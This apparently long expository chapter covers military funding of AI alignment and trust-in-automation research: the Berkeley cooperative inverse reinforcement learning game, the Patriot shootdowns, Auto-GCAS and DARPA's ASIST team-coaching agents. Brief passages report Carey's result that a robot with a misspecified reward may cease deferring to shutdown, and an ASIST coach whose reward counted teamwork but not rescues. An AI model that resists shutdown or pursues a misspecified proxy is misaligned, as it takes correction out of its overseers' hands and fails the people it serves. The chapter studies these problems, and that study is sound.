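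The reviewers liked having one framework for several kinds of teaching, but one found the theoretical results fairly straightforward and another thought two of the proofs were unclear or wrong. One also asked for evidence that the approach works in practice. Some evidence came in 2025, when Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. The assistant had to infer which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures its partner wanted, and people finished buildings in fewer actions with its help.

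### What happens when the robot misunderstands people

The main objection to the theory is that the robot needs a correct model of how the person's behaviour depends on what they want. In the office example, two staples are evidence about θ only because the robot knows the rule the person follows. If the person made staples because the paperclip wire had run out, the robot would still make 90 more.

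Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw part of this problem in their own experiment when they varied how rational the robot assumed its teacher to be. A robot that assumed random behaviour learned nothing, and one that assumed perfect behaviour could not distinguish between preferences that led to the same best path. Regret was lowest when the assumed rationality was between these extremes.

Two years later, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), including three of the original four researchers, pointed out in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the robot's plan was optimal only if the person always chose the best action. Because people don't, their method lets the robot plan for a person who makes mistakes, for example one who chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ). Q is how well the action would turn out for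 the person, given how the robot will respond, and β is how reliably the person picks good actions, with 0 meaning that they choose at random. For two actions and a β of 1, the probability formula is the same one that RLHF commonly uses for comparisons.

The same change made the game much easier to solve. The original coordinator had to consider every rule the person might follow. In one of Malik and colleagues' examples, a person and a robot cook a meal, and at each step each can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. With two possible recipes, there are 4² = 16 rules for the person, which combine with the robot's four actions to make 64 choices. With ten recipes, there would be more than four million. Their method works out how the person would respond to each of the robot's plans, so the robot only has to consider its own four actions.

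This reply deals with imperfect people, but the robot still needs information about how they are imperfect. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone can't provide it. Someone who makes two staples may like staples and choose well, or like paperclips and choose badly, and both explanations fit anything the person does. They also showed that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. The robot's designers therefore have to make assumptions about people that the robot cannot check by watching them.

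In a related paper, the four Berkeley researchers argued that a robot which is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let the person switch it off, because someone who reaches for the switch probably knows something the robot doesn't. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) showed that this reason can disappear if the designers make a mistake in the reward functions the robot considers. In the office example, the robot assumes that every item has some value, divided between paperclips and staples. A person who wants neither cannot tell it so, whatever items they make. Carey concluded that obedience to a shutdown command should depend on a small component that engineers can verify, not on the whole model being right.

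Every method of learning from people makes assumptions of this kind. RLHF and TAMER, for example, both depend on assumptions about how people give feedback. The Berkeley theory's assumption is at least explicit, so others can question and change it. That helps research, but it doesn't make a robot with the wrong model any safer.

### What DARPA asked for and what it got

The July 2016 version of the paper lists funding from DARPA's SIMPLEX (Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery) programme and a National Science Foundation fellowship for Hadfield-Menell. DARPA announced SIMPLEX in September 2014 in *New Mathematical Tools Seen as Key to Maximizing Value of Scientific Data*. The programme was meant to develop tools that combined data and knowledge from different sciences, so that researchers could form hypotheses and make discoveries faster. Its manager, Reza Ghanadan, wanted to "represent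 complex forms of knowledge in computable form".

The best evidence that DARPA had this kind of research in mind is the phrase "autonomous systems", which the announcement lists among its fields of interest, along with neuroscience and climate science. An earlier notice, DARPA's *Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery (SIMPLEX) Proposers’ Day* (2014), also asked for mathematical frameworks that would apply to many fields, and the Berkeley game is a general mathematical framework. But neither announcement mentions teaching a machine or working out what a person wants, and the Berkeley paper doesn't analyse any scientific data.

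The researchers' interest in the problem also predated the programme. Russell had proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. The 2010 edition of his textbook described a vacuum robot that gets a reward for cleaning up dirt, and so repeatedly dumps the same dirt and cleans it up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to explain why alignment is difficult.

The published version of the paper adds three sponsors: the Berkeley Deep Drive Center, which studies self-driving technology; Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell directs; and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of advanced technology. It also lists a contract with the Defense Sciences Office, the part of DARPA that funds high-risk research across science and engineering. The "15" in the contract number stands for fiscal 2015, which began just after the SIMPLEX call, so the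 contract may be the SIMPLEX award listed a second time.

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute, one of the civilian sponsors, gave Russell a grant for a project called "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning". If any sponsor encouraged the researchers to work on alignment, it was much more likely the institute than DARPA, though Russell was already interested in the subject when he applied.

DARPA paid for some of the work, but the programme's announcements suggest that the agency did not choose the problem. The award may have covered a broader project at Berkeley and left its researchers free to pursue a question of their own.

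Civilian researchers have used the theory mainly to think about alignment. The Future of Life Institute listed the paper among work relevant to long-term AI safety, but it had helped fund the paper and so was not a neutral judge. Malik and colleagues extended the theory, and Russell later built much of his book *Human Compatible* (2019) around it under the name "assistance games". Companies that train chatbots have mostly used RLHF instead.

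### Military money for inverse reinforcement learning

The research that the Berkeley paper built on has an older link with DARPA. Abbeel and Andrew Ng developed apprenticeship learning at Stanford in 2004. Their program uses an expert's demonstrations to search for behaviour that covers the same features in the same proportions. If the real reward is a weighted sum of those features, this behaviour earns as much reward as the expert's, even if the program never finds the right weights.

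DARPA paid for this research on apprenticeship learning through a contract that the Department of the Interior administered. Researchers on CALO, the office assistant project that led to Siri, cited the same contract number, NBCHD030010. DARPA had asked for an assistant that learned from its user, which is close to the aim of apprenticeship learning. The tests, however, used grids and a simulated motorway instead of office work. One of the researchers drove on the motorway for two minutes in each of five styles. In one style, the driver tried to hit as many other cars as possible, and the program learned this style as well. CALO may have encouraged research on learning from people, but the project evidently did not determine the choice of tasks.

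The robot in the navigation experiment used a different method, from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). To predict drivers' routes, Ziebart and colleagues collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Their method assumes that the probability of a route is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, so routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a driver sometimes takes one with a lower reward. Its predicted routes overlapped with the real ones for 79% of their distance on average, compared with 72% for a program that chose the fastest route.

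Ziebart and colleagues named no sponsor. They could still have had military money, but their motive was clearly civilian, and nothing in the method depends on a military problem. Only one of the two main methods behind the Berkeley experiment had an acknowledged DARPA contract.

Military support for this field continued. According to *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Abbeel has received awards for young researchers from both DARPA and the Office of Naval Research. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), on how to test whether a robot's values match a person's, acknowledges funding from the Air Force, the Navy and the Army, as well as the National Science Foundation. Some of this funding went to Anca Dragan's laboratory at Berkeley and some to a robotics laboratory in Texas.

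The Texas laboratory also worked on *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), with support from the Navy, the Army and the National Science Foundation. A robot that acts on an average estimate can overlook a small chance of a very bad outcome, so the method lets a designer decide how much weight the robot should give to that chance. For both papers, the Army's money came partly through a cooperative agreement, under which the government normally expects to be more involved in the research than under a grant. The acknowledgements don't describe the Army's involvement. Military agencies were clearly willing to pay for alignment research, but no published call shows that they asked for these particular methods.

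### Russell's campaign against autonomous weapons

Russell has been one of the most prominent scientific opponents of lethal autonomous weapons. In a May 2015 comment in *Nature*, he urged AI researchers to take a position on them, as physicists had on nuclear weapons and biologists on biological ones. He expected such weapons to become so numerous and agile that people would be "utterly defenceless".

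He also criticised DARPA by name, writing that two of its programmes foreshadowed the weapons he wanted to prevent. One aimed to fly small drones through buildings at high speed without a pilot. The other aimed to let a team of aircraft carry out every step of a strike when jamming had cut them off from their commander. He wrote this the year after the SIMPLEX call and the year before he and his colleagues thanked DARPA for its support.

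That July, Russell signed an open letter from AI and robotics researchers that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, appears in the same list of acknowledgements as the agency Russell had criticised. In 2017 he helped the institute make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones kill students and politicians. At the end, Russell says that AI could bring enormous benefits, "even in defense", but that letting machines choose to kill people would be devastating to security and freedom. In his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, he again said that he did not object to every military use of AI, and that better detection of surprise attacks, for example, could be beneficial.

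Taking the grant was consistent with Russell's public statements, because he objects to a type of weapon, not to defence agencies or their money. The grant did not stop him from criticising DARPA. Some other researchers refuse all military funding.

The theory might also help to build the weapons Russell opposes. It describes a robot that serves one person, and θ can represent a commander's wish to destroy a target as easily as a preference for staples. Russell acknowledged a version of this problem in *Human Compatible*, where he argued that a machine loyal only to its owner would help a selfish owner at other people's expense. The 2016 paper mentions groups of people with competing aims only as a possible extension.

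The theory favours human control while the person and the robot can communicate, because the robot gains by asking questions and accepting correction. But it also covers a robot that has finished learning and is on its own, such as an armed aircraft whose link to its commander has been jammed. Such a robot acts on its average estimate of what the person wants. It will hold back only if its designers included holding back as an option and that option scores better than attacking.

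## Pilots, soldiers and the study of trust in automation

DARPA's teachable machines and the Berkeley theory were meant to make machines adapt to people. The armed services also paid psychologists to study how people adapt to machines. Operators who trust a machine too little switch it off, wasting the money the service spent on it, while those who trust it too much stop checking it and miss its errors.

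*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) gives an example of too little trust. In 2007 the Army sent an armed robot called SWORD to Iraq, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to be safe. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of US Air Force slides released through a society of air safety investigators, links a similar reluctance to a Black Hawk helicopter crash that killed 11 Marines and National Guardsmen.

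### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known case of too much trust comes from the invasion of Iraq. The Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can launch missiles with or without an operator's approval. On 23 March 2003, an American battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April, another battery killed the pilot of a US Navy Hornet, which the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

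The crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado made the decision to fire. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide, and that the US Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called for more operator involvement and control.

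The board also noted that few of the aircraft and missiles in the sky were hostile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles. Suppose a system recognises every real missile and mistakes one sortie in 1,000 for a missile. It would raise nine true alarms and 41 false ones, so 82% of its alarms would be wrong. A crew that has practised mainly against hostile targets may have learned to trust the same alarms almost completely.

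Too much trust is only part of the explanation. The British inquiry also blamed the system's broad criteria for classifying missiles and the battery's missing communications equipment. The Tornado had not answered the battery's identification signal. With a minute to decide and no other source of information, the crew had little reason to doubt the computer. John Hawley, an ARL psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the Army, argued that people are bad at monitoring a machine that is usually right, and that crews needed much deeper training to do it.

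### Lee and See on appropriate reliance

John Lee and Katrina See of the University of Iowa published the most influential account of the problem, *Trust in Automation*, in 2004. They defined trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour that depends on trust but also on other things, such as how busy the person is. An operator who has no time to do a job themselves may rely on a machine they distrust.

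Use also affects trust, because people learn about a machine by using it. An operator who distrusts a machine from the start will seldom use it and so will see little evidence that could change their mind. Lee and See argued that people base their trust on what the machine does, how it works and why its designers built it. Trust based only on past performance can fail suddenly when conditions change, because the operator doesn't know which conditions matter.

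Lee and See's standard was appropriate reliance, which requires more than the right average level of trust. Suppose a machine identifies vehicles correctly 90% of the time in clear air and 60% of the time in dust, while its operator manages 75% in both. If half of the work is in each condition, the operator is right 75% of the time whether they always follow the machine or never do, so persuading them to trust it more in general would not help. An operator who follows it only in clear air is right 82.5% of the time. Lee and See called this sensitivity to changes in a machine's ability "resolution".

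The armed services had an urgent use for research on trust in automation, but industrial psychologists had already identified the problem. In the early 1990s, Lee and Neville Moray studied trust by asking people to run a simulated pasteurisation plant. A pump sometimes failed, and the operators could choose between automatic and manual control.

### What changes people's trust in robots

By 2011, Hancock and colleagues had enough experiments on robots to combine the results. They worked at two universities and ARL, which funded the research through a contract with the University of Central Florida. They found 29 studies from 1996 to 2010. Ten of these provided 69 correlations between trust and another factor, and 11 provided 47 comparisons between groups.

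A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Hancock and colleagues compared groups using Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. A d of 0.71 means that the average person in one group trusts the robot more than about 76% of the people in the other, if trust follows a bell curve.

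*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), which had US government support, extended the analysis from robots to automation of all kinds. It used 164 group comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies.

| Factors | Robots, 2011: correlation | Robots, 2011: group difference | Automation, 2016: correlation | Automation, 2016: group difference |
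|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The machine | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| The person | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| The task and surroundings | 0.11 | 0.47 | Too few studies | Too few studies |

Hancock and colleagues found in 2011 that a robot's performance, such as its reliability and rate of false alarms, had the strongest relationship with trust, with a correlation of 0.34 and a d of 0.71. Its other attributes, such as its personality or resemblance to a person, had a correlation of only 0.03, but a d of 0.47. The d for performance and the result for personal factors each came from only two studies, and the two on personal factors disagreed widely, with values of 0.01 and −0.88. Hancock and colleagues warned against concluding that the person doesn't matter, and the larger 2016 analysis showed that the person does.

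*Evolving Trust in Robots*, a further update by researchers in Florida and at the Air Force Research Laboratory, lists the Energy Department's Office of Science as its sponsor. It confirmed the three broad groups of factors and added more specific ones. According to a summary in *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, the robot still affected trust more than the person did, but personal factors such as satisfaction with the interaction now also had a significant effect.

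These averages are a good guide to what raises or lowers trust, but they don't measure calibration. People can trust a reliable robot more than an unreliable one and still trust both too much. Even performance, which had a correlation of 0.34 with trust, accounted for only about 12% of the variation in trust (0.34 squared). Nearly all of the 2011 evidence came from asking people once, after an interaction, how much they trusted the robot. Hancock and colleagues noted that what people say about trusting a robot does not always match what they do.

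### Showing operators what an agent is thinking

If trust should depend on what a machine can do in a particular situation, the operator needs to understand that situation and how the machine is handling it. Jessie Chen, the ARL scientist among the 2011 authors, addressed this in 2014 with a model of what an agent should display. Its three levels are adapted from Mica Endsley's theory of how people keep track of a situation by noticing, understanding and predicting events.

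A robot truck, for example, might report at level 1 (its current action and goal) that it is turning towards a bridge. At level 2 (its reasoning), it would report that the main road is blocked. At level 3 (its predictions and their uncertainty), it would report that it should arrive in ten minutes but cannot determine whether the bridge can take its weight. An operator who knows that the bridge is weak would then have a good reason to overrule the truck.

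Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested the model in an experiment published in 2016, as part of a Pentagon project on managing several uncrewed vehicles at once. Participants directed air, ground and sea vehicles on simulated missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended a best plan and a second choice. Every participant completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels. In each set, the agent's first choice was wrong three times because it had not accounted for information such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

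Someone who always accepted the first choice would therefore have been right five times out of eight. As the agent displayed more information, participants got better at accepting its good plans and rejecting its bad ones. They also trusted it more and found it easier to use. Decisions took no longer, and neither the participants' own ratings nor the objective measures showed the increase in workload that Mercado and colleagues had reason to fear.

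The agent was no more reliable when it explained itself, so the increase in trust is not a benefit on its own. The better choices are stronger evidence for the model, but they came from a task with two plans on a screen and no danger, so they don't show how a crew would cope with the same display in combat.

Giving people more information about an agent's advice does not always make them less complacent. Julia Wright, Chen and colleagues had people supervise a simulated convoy with help from a route-planning agent. When the agent gave its reasons, people were less likely to accept bad advice without thinking. When the researchers added an ambiguous detail, people became more complacent again.

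### Pilots and a system that takes the controls

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, gave the Air Force a chance to study trust outside the laboratory. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the system takes the controls, pulls the aircraft up and hands control back. It is meant for pilots who have lost their bearings or passed out under heavy acceleration. The Air Force had been developing such a system since at least 1983, against what the ASASI slides call "fierce resistance from the pilot community". The Air Force added it to the fleet in 2014. Pilots could turn it off, so it could protect them only if they trusted it enough to leave it on.

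The Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) funded a study of trust in automation from 2012 to 2014 (Lachance, 2015, *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*). Nhut Ho, an engineering professor at California State University, Northridge, led it with partners from NASA and the Air Force. His team questioned pilots, engineers and managers. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base answered a survey and then gave interviews of 20 to 60 minutes.

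The pilots cared most about false alarms. Earlier systems only sounded a warning, often when there was no danger, and a warning can't help an unconscious pilot. For Auto-GCAS, the developers first measured how late a pull-up had to come for pilots not to find it a nuisance. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort, and then rated their anxiety. The ratings showed the developers whether the pilots had pulled up earlier or later than intended.

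The "nuisance budget" is the time between that point and the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. If, for example, pilots accept a pull-up three seconds before impact and the aircraft needs to begin one at least two seconds before, the system has one second in which it can act without interfering with the pilot or letting the aircraft hit the ground. The design rules rank doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second and avoiding a collision third.

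Three other features raised trust. The system was designed to prevent up to 98% of the ground collisions on record, and the test pilots had seen it work. Two arrows on the display moved toward each other as a pull-up approached, so the manoeuvre did not surprise the pilot. The pull-up was the one pilots learn in training, with the wings level and a force of five times gravity.

Lyons and colleagues worried that the arrows could also encourage too much trust. Pilots in a mock dogfight might use them to judge how low they could fly, relying on the system as a safety net. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they had without it. The interviews could not show whether this assumption was right, and test pilots who had worked on the system were likely to think well of it.

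Researchers studied the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) in ordinary squadrons. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* analysed a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots, taken shortly after the system entered service. Researchers also planned a four-year field study with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reported on the first year, when pilots were interviewed about subjects including the system's reputation and the stories they had heard about it. Most pilots accepted and trusted the system.

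Some of those stories were about pilots the system had saved. In early 2015 the Air Force credited it with its first save, of an F-16 in Syria. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* described a pilot from an allied country who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and later met the engineers and test pilots whose work had saved him. By then the Air Force credited the system with saving four pilots. The ASASI slides list those saves and name "visibility" among the things that built trust.

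A save is persuasive because it shows the system doing what sceptics doubted it could, in a squadron much like their own, but it is weaker evidence of reliability. A system that prevented only 70% of crashes would still have a 24% chance of succeeding the first four times (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Pilots also hear less about an unnecessary pull-up that did no harm, or about someone who flew lower because of the arrows. Publicising saves will raise pilots' trust in the system even if it was already high enough.

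The Air Force chose this research problem, and the results fit what psychologists had found in laboratories. But Ho's study began when the system was nearly ready for service, so it mostly explained a success that engineers and test pilots had already achieved. It contributed questions for the later field study and advice for designers of future systems.

### When soldiers are right not to trust

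A military service that pays for trust research usually already wants to use the machine, so there is a risk that researchers will treat distrust as a fault in the operator. Hancock and colleagues cited the unused robots when arguing that "training that encourages trust in specific robots is necessary". Yet the soldiers who didn't use SWORD had seen or heard of an armed robot moving when it shouldn't have. That was a sensible reason not to use it, and training them to feel differently could have put them in danger.

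The sponsor's language supports the objection. In its 2026 call for proposals, *Research Interests of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research*, AFOSR asks for research on the "establishment, maintenance, and repair of trust" but does not mention reducing unwarranted trust. It also asks for studies of how a machine's appearance, voice and personality affect trust. A designer can change all three without making the machine more reliable. The survey of 142 F-16 pilots used a model of technology acceptance, in which the outcome of interest is whether people adopt a product.

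Calibrating trust in automation includes distrusting it when that is justified. Lee and See advised designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. In Mercado's experiment, participants did well partly by rejecting the agent's bad plans. The developers of Auto-GCAS won over a hostile group of pilots mainly by changing the system to address their complaint about false alarms.

This is a good answer to the charge that the theory is biased, but researchers don't always follow the theory. Lyons and colleagues cited Lee and See for advice on how "to increase trust". A study that measures only whether trust went up can't show whether people learned to trust the machine as much as it deserved or were just persuaded to trust it more. To show that, it also has to record how often the machine was right and whether people relied on it at the right times, as Mercado and colleagues did.

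The trust studies do examine the operator more than the machine, as critics also complain, but military research as a whole does not. In *Trusted Partners* (2021), Konaev, Huang and Chahal found that few US military programmes on autonomy or AI studied trust directly. Most tried to build trust into the system through features such as reliability and explanations. Konaev and her colleagues thought the Pentagon needed more research on people, including on how attitudes differ between allies. In one survey they cited, 70% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 25% of Americans.

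### Over-reliance on civilian AI

Civilian researchers now study the same problem in people who take advice from AI. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang and two colleagues at IBM asked people to predict strangers' incomes with the help of a model. Showing the model's confidence in each prediction helped people calibrate their trust but didn't make their decisions more accurate. The researchers suggested that for decisions to improve, people also need to know something the model doesn't. Likewise, in the dusty road example, the operator gained by switching only because they were better than the machine in dust.

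Other results suggest that explanations may not fix over-reliance. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that an AI system's explanations made people more likely to accept its advice, whether it was right or wrong. In the same year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard reduced over-reliance by making people think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. The 199 participants liked the most effective designs least, so a company that judged its product by customer satisfaction would probably choose a less effective design.

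AI companies and lawmakers have also taken up this concern. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it listed over-reliance among the risks and warned that a model's errors can become more dangerous as the model becomes more accurate, because users stop looking for them. The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough thought. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed that concept in the 1990s, partly through NASA-supported research on airline pilots.

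The military therefore deserves only part of the credit for the idea. Its clearest contribution is to research on robots. In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues at British and Swiss universities used the Army-funded analysis of 2011 as a "roadmap" for finding and selecting newer studies. They screened 5,309 abstracts. Experiments on a robot's performance were again the most likely to raise trust, although the differences between kinds of experiment were not statistically significant. Researchers who design robots for stroke patients also use the 2011 findings. Studies of over-reliance on AI advice draw more on Lee and See's concepts than on any particular military experiment.

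### The cuts of 2025

In March 2025 the U.S. Department of Defense (2025) announced that it was ending the social-science portfolio of its research and engineering office to concentrate on technologies it considered essential. It cancelled 91 studies and expected to save more than $30 million in the first year. The cuts included the Minerva Research Initiative, which had paid university social scientists to study security problems since 2008.

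A researcher wrote in Breaking Defense (2025) that the Pentagon had ended three of their team's projects. In one, an Army-funded project on AI policy, the team was studying how predictions about AI, from utopian to dystopian, influence defence decisions. That is close to studying trust calibration in a whole department, since a department, like an individual, can expect too much or too little of a machine.

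The Air Force's Trust and Influence programme survived. It belongs to AFOSR, not to the office that closed its portfolio. The Air Force presented it to researchers at Ohio State University in spring 2025, and the 2026 call still invites proposals. Most AFOSR grants last three years and pay $100,000 to $300,000 a year. The call offers about $200 million across all subjects, from rocket fuel to neuroscience, so that total can't be used to tell whether funding for trust research has risen or fallen.

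Because the programme survived, we can learn little from 2025 about whether the field could manage without its sponsor. Its survival does suggest that research on trust was safer than other social science when the Air Force could connect it with machines it wanted to use. In the 2026 call, AFOSR stated that its programme descriptions advance the administration's priorities, as an executive order required. A political decision could therefore change what trust researchers study without closing their programme.

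The same call also covers research closer to alignment and oversight. A programme on machine intelligence includes work on machines that tell people how uncertain they are, and on models of a human teammate's intent, preferences and "degree of rationality", much like those in the Berkeley theory. Another programme is meant to find the point at which a machine's speed or complexity "overwhelms human judgment". A crew with one minute to identify a Tornado had probably already passed that point, and research on where it lies would be useful well beyond the Air Force.

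The Air Force still has a practical reason to fund this research. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the service's plans for AI agents depend on making commanders and operators comfortable with them, through new doctrine, training and permissions. Universities can find other funding for laboratory experiments, as the later research on robots shows. They would find it much harder to replace access to fighter pilots, which Lyons and colleagues obtained only with support from people inside the Air Force.

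## ASIST: an artificial coach for human teams

The programme began with DARPA's call for proposals, *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)* (2019). DARPA wanted software agents that would infer their human teammates' goals and beliefs, including mistaken ones. The agents would then predict what the teammates would do and need, and step in to help.

Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. In a standard test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child with a theory of mind says that Sally will look in the basket, because Sally doesn't know that Anne moved it.

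### A problem and a test chosen by the sponsor

DARPA chose the problem and shaped much of the test. It suggested Minecraft as a possible test environment a year before the pandemic made an online game convenient. Some groups would build the agents and others would develop theories about teams. A single contractor, barred from both jobs, would run the experiments so that developers did not evaluate their own agents. The theorists had to register their hypotheses in advance, with the direction and rough size of each expected effect, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as a prediction. They registered 47 hypotheses for the first study.

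Six groups built agents, including teams at Carnegie Mellon, the University of Arizona and the University of Southern California. Arizona State University ran the experiments with Aptima, a company that specialises in human performance.

By July 2021 DARPA had settled on agents that would coach human teams. In the workshop slides *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)*, programme manager Joshua Elliott and Sandberg (2021) described coaches that would find and correct a team's problems. They listed uses including hostage rescue, battlefield first aid, network security and "force application".

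ASIST aimed to build agents that matched a human coach, and to have more than 95% of users report trusting the agent by the last phase. It set the trust target before anyone knew how good the agents' advice would be. A poor coach that people trusted too much could have met that target, so it did not test whether users' trust matched the quality of the coaching.

### How an agent could find a false belief

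In the team experiments, three people in different places searched a damaged building in Minecraft for victims. They had different jobs, such as treating victims or clearing rubble, and they could talk to one another. Some victims needed all three players at once.

*Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which the members of each of 64 teams had different information. Each player's map showed the victims and rubble in a different part of the building. Players could also leave numbered blocks at doors as messages. In two players' legends, block 1 meant "no victim here" and block 2 meant "regular victim here", while the third player's legend reversed these meanings. Because the researchers knew who had which legend, they could check whether an agent's guesses about a player's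 beliefs were right.

In an invented example, Red finds an empty room and leaves block 1 at the door. Blue has the reversed legend, so Blue thinks there is a victim inside and goes in. The agent cannot see the legends and starts with a probability of 1/3 that Blue has the reversed one. Players enter 80% of the rooms they think contain a victim and 20% of those they think are empty, so Blue's entry is four times as likely if Blue has the reversed legend. The odds go from 1:2 to 4:2, which is a probability of 2/3. If Blue then enters another room with a 1 at the door, the odds become 16:2 and the probability 8/9. Speech can reveal which legend Blue has sooner, for example if Blue announces a plan to fetch the victim from the empty room.

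A coach must also decide whether to interrupt. Suppose a message takes Blue six seconds to read and could prevent a wasted 12-second visit. Before Blue has done anything, the expected saving is 12 × 1/3 = 4 seconds, so the coach should stay quiet. After one wrong entry, the expected saving rises to 12 × 2/3 = 8 seconds, so it should speak. Someone has to choose these values. *Socratic* (2025) describes a separate coaching system whose developers set the penalty for interrupting at zero in a flood-rescue game, because any small delay was justified if it helped the rescue.

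The ASIST groups' methods ranged from probability calculations of this general kind to neural networks.

### How well the agents read people

The programme started with single players. In the evaluation led by Huang (2023), 57 people each played three ten-minute missions. Players earned 2 points per second of rescue time for high-risk victims and 1.3 for low-risk ones, but high-risk victims died after five minutes. A device beeped once outside a room that held only low-risk victims and twice if at least one was high-risk. The researchers explained both the points and the beeps to a third of the players, only the points to another third, and neither to the rest.

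The agents had to infer what each player had learned in training and predict whether the player would rescue the victim in view. Three of the six agents attempted both tasks. Three graduate students performed the same tasks while watching video of the games.

| Who judged | Correct about the player's training | Correct about the next rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 61.7% | 67.3% |
| Carnegie Mellon's agent | 74.7% | 70.4% |
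| Another group's agent | 64% | 76% |
| Arizona's agent | 80% | 96% |

Guessing the training would be right a third of the time. The agents did better than the students, but they also had survey answers and a log of every action, and the agents' developers reported the results. Huang thought the students might have relied too much on what players said. A player who announced that they would save a high-risk victim next might still stop for a low-risk one, because the low-risk victim would be hard to find again.

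With teams, the result was reversed. Freeman and colleagues asked six agents and several human observers to predict each team's final score, infer which map and which legend a player had, and predict whether the player with the odd legend would enter a marked room. The observers beat every agent on all four tasks. On measures with a maximum of 1, the observers beat guessing by an average of 0.47 and the agents by 0.35.

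The agents were furthest behind on the two tasks about false beliefs, which were the closest to what DARPA had asked for. They got better at identifying legends as a mission went on, but not maps, probably because players often ignored their maps, so what they did and said gave the agents little evidence of which map they had.

### Whether the advice helped

In ASIST's next study, Study 3, the agents were allowed to speak. Each team had an agent, a human advisor or no advisor. In *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023) reported that, across the full set of experiments, teams with a human advisor did not perform significantly better than teams with none. This makes DARPA's goal of matching a human coach hard to interpret for this game.

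Their own agent, from the University of Southern California, advised 13 teams, which got the lowest mission scores and were the worst at finishing tasks they had started. But these teams scored highest for collective effort, above even the teams with a human advisor. This looks like an alignment failure, because the agent's reward function counted teamwork but not rescues, and the agent had no model of the task. The evidence is weak, though, because these teams had scored lower on game skills beforehand, and the agent intervened less than any other advisor.

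Some of the agent's messages seemed to work. When it pointed out that a player was ignoring requests, the problem became less frequent in 12 of 18 trials. When it suggested that someone help a player with many unanswered requests, the problem eased in only 2 of 20. The agent intervened when things were going badly, so some improvement might have happened anyway. *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, another analysis of these missions, found that timely information helped teams, while purely motivational messages harmed their performance.

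The agents did change how people talked. In *TRIBE*, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026) sorted transcripts from 111 Study 3 teams by topic and tracked how each team's conversation shifted during a mission. The pattern in teams advised by each of the six agents differed significantly from that in teams without an advisor, but the pattern in teams with human advisors did not.

Teams without an advisor also had the kind of conversation associated with high scores in 16 of 28 missions, compared with nine of 28 for teams advised by the Southern California agent. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues concluded that the stronger teams had, by chance, been the ones without an advisor. However, they judged the teams by conversations during the missions, which an agent could already have affected, so bad advice might have produced the same pattern. Two of the colleagues, Pynadath and Gurney, had built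 the Southern California agent.

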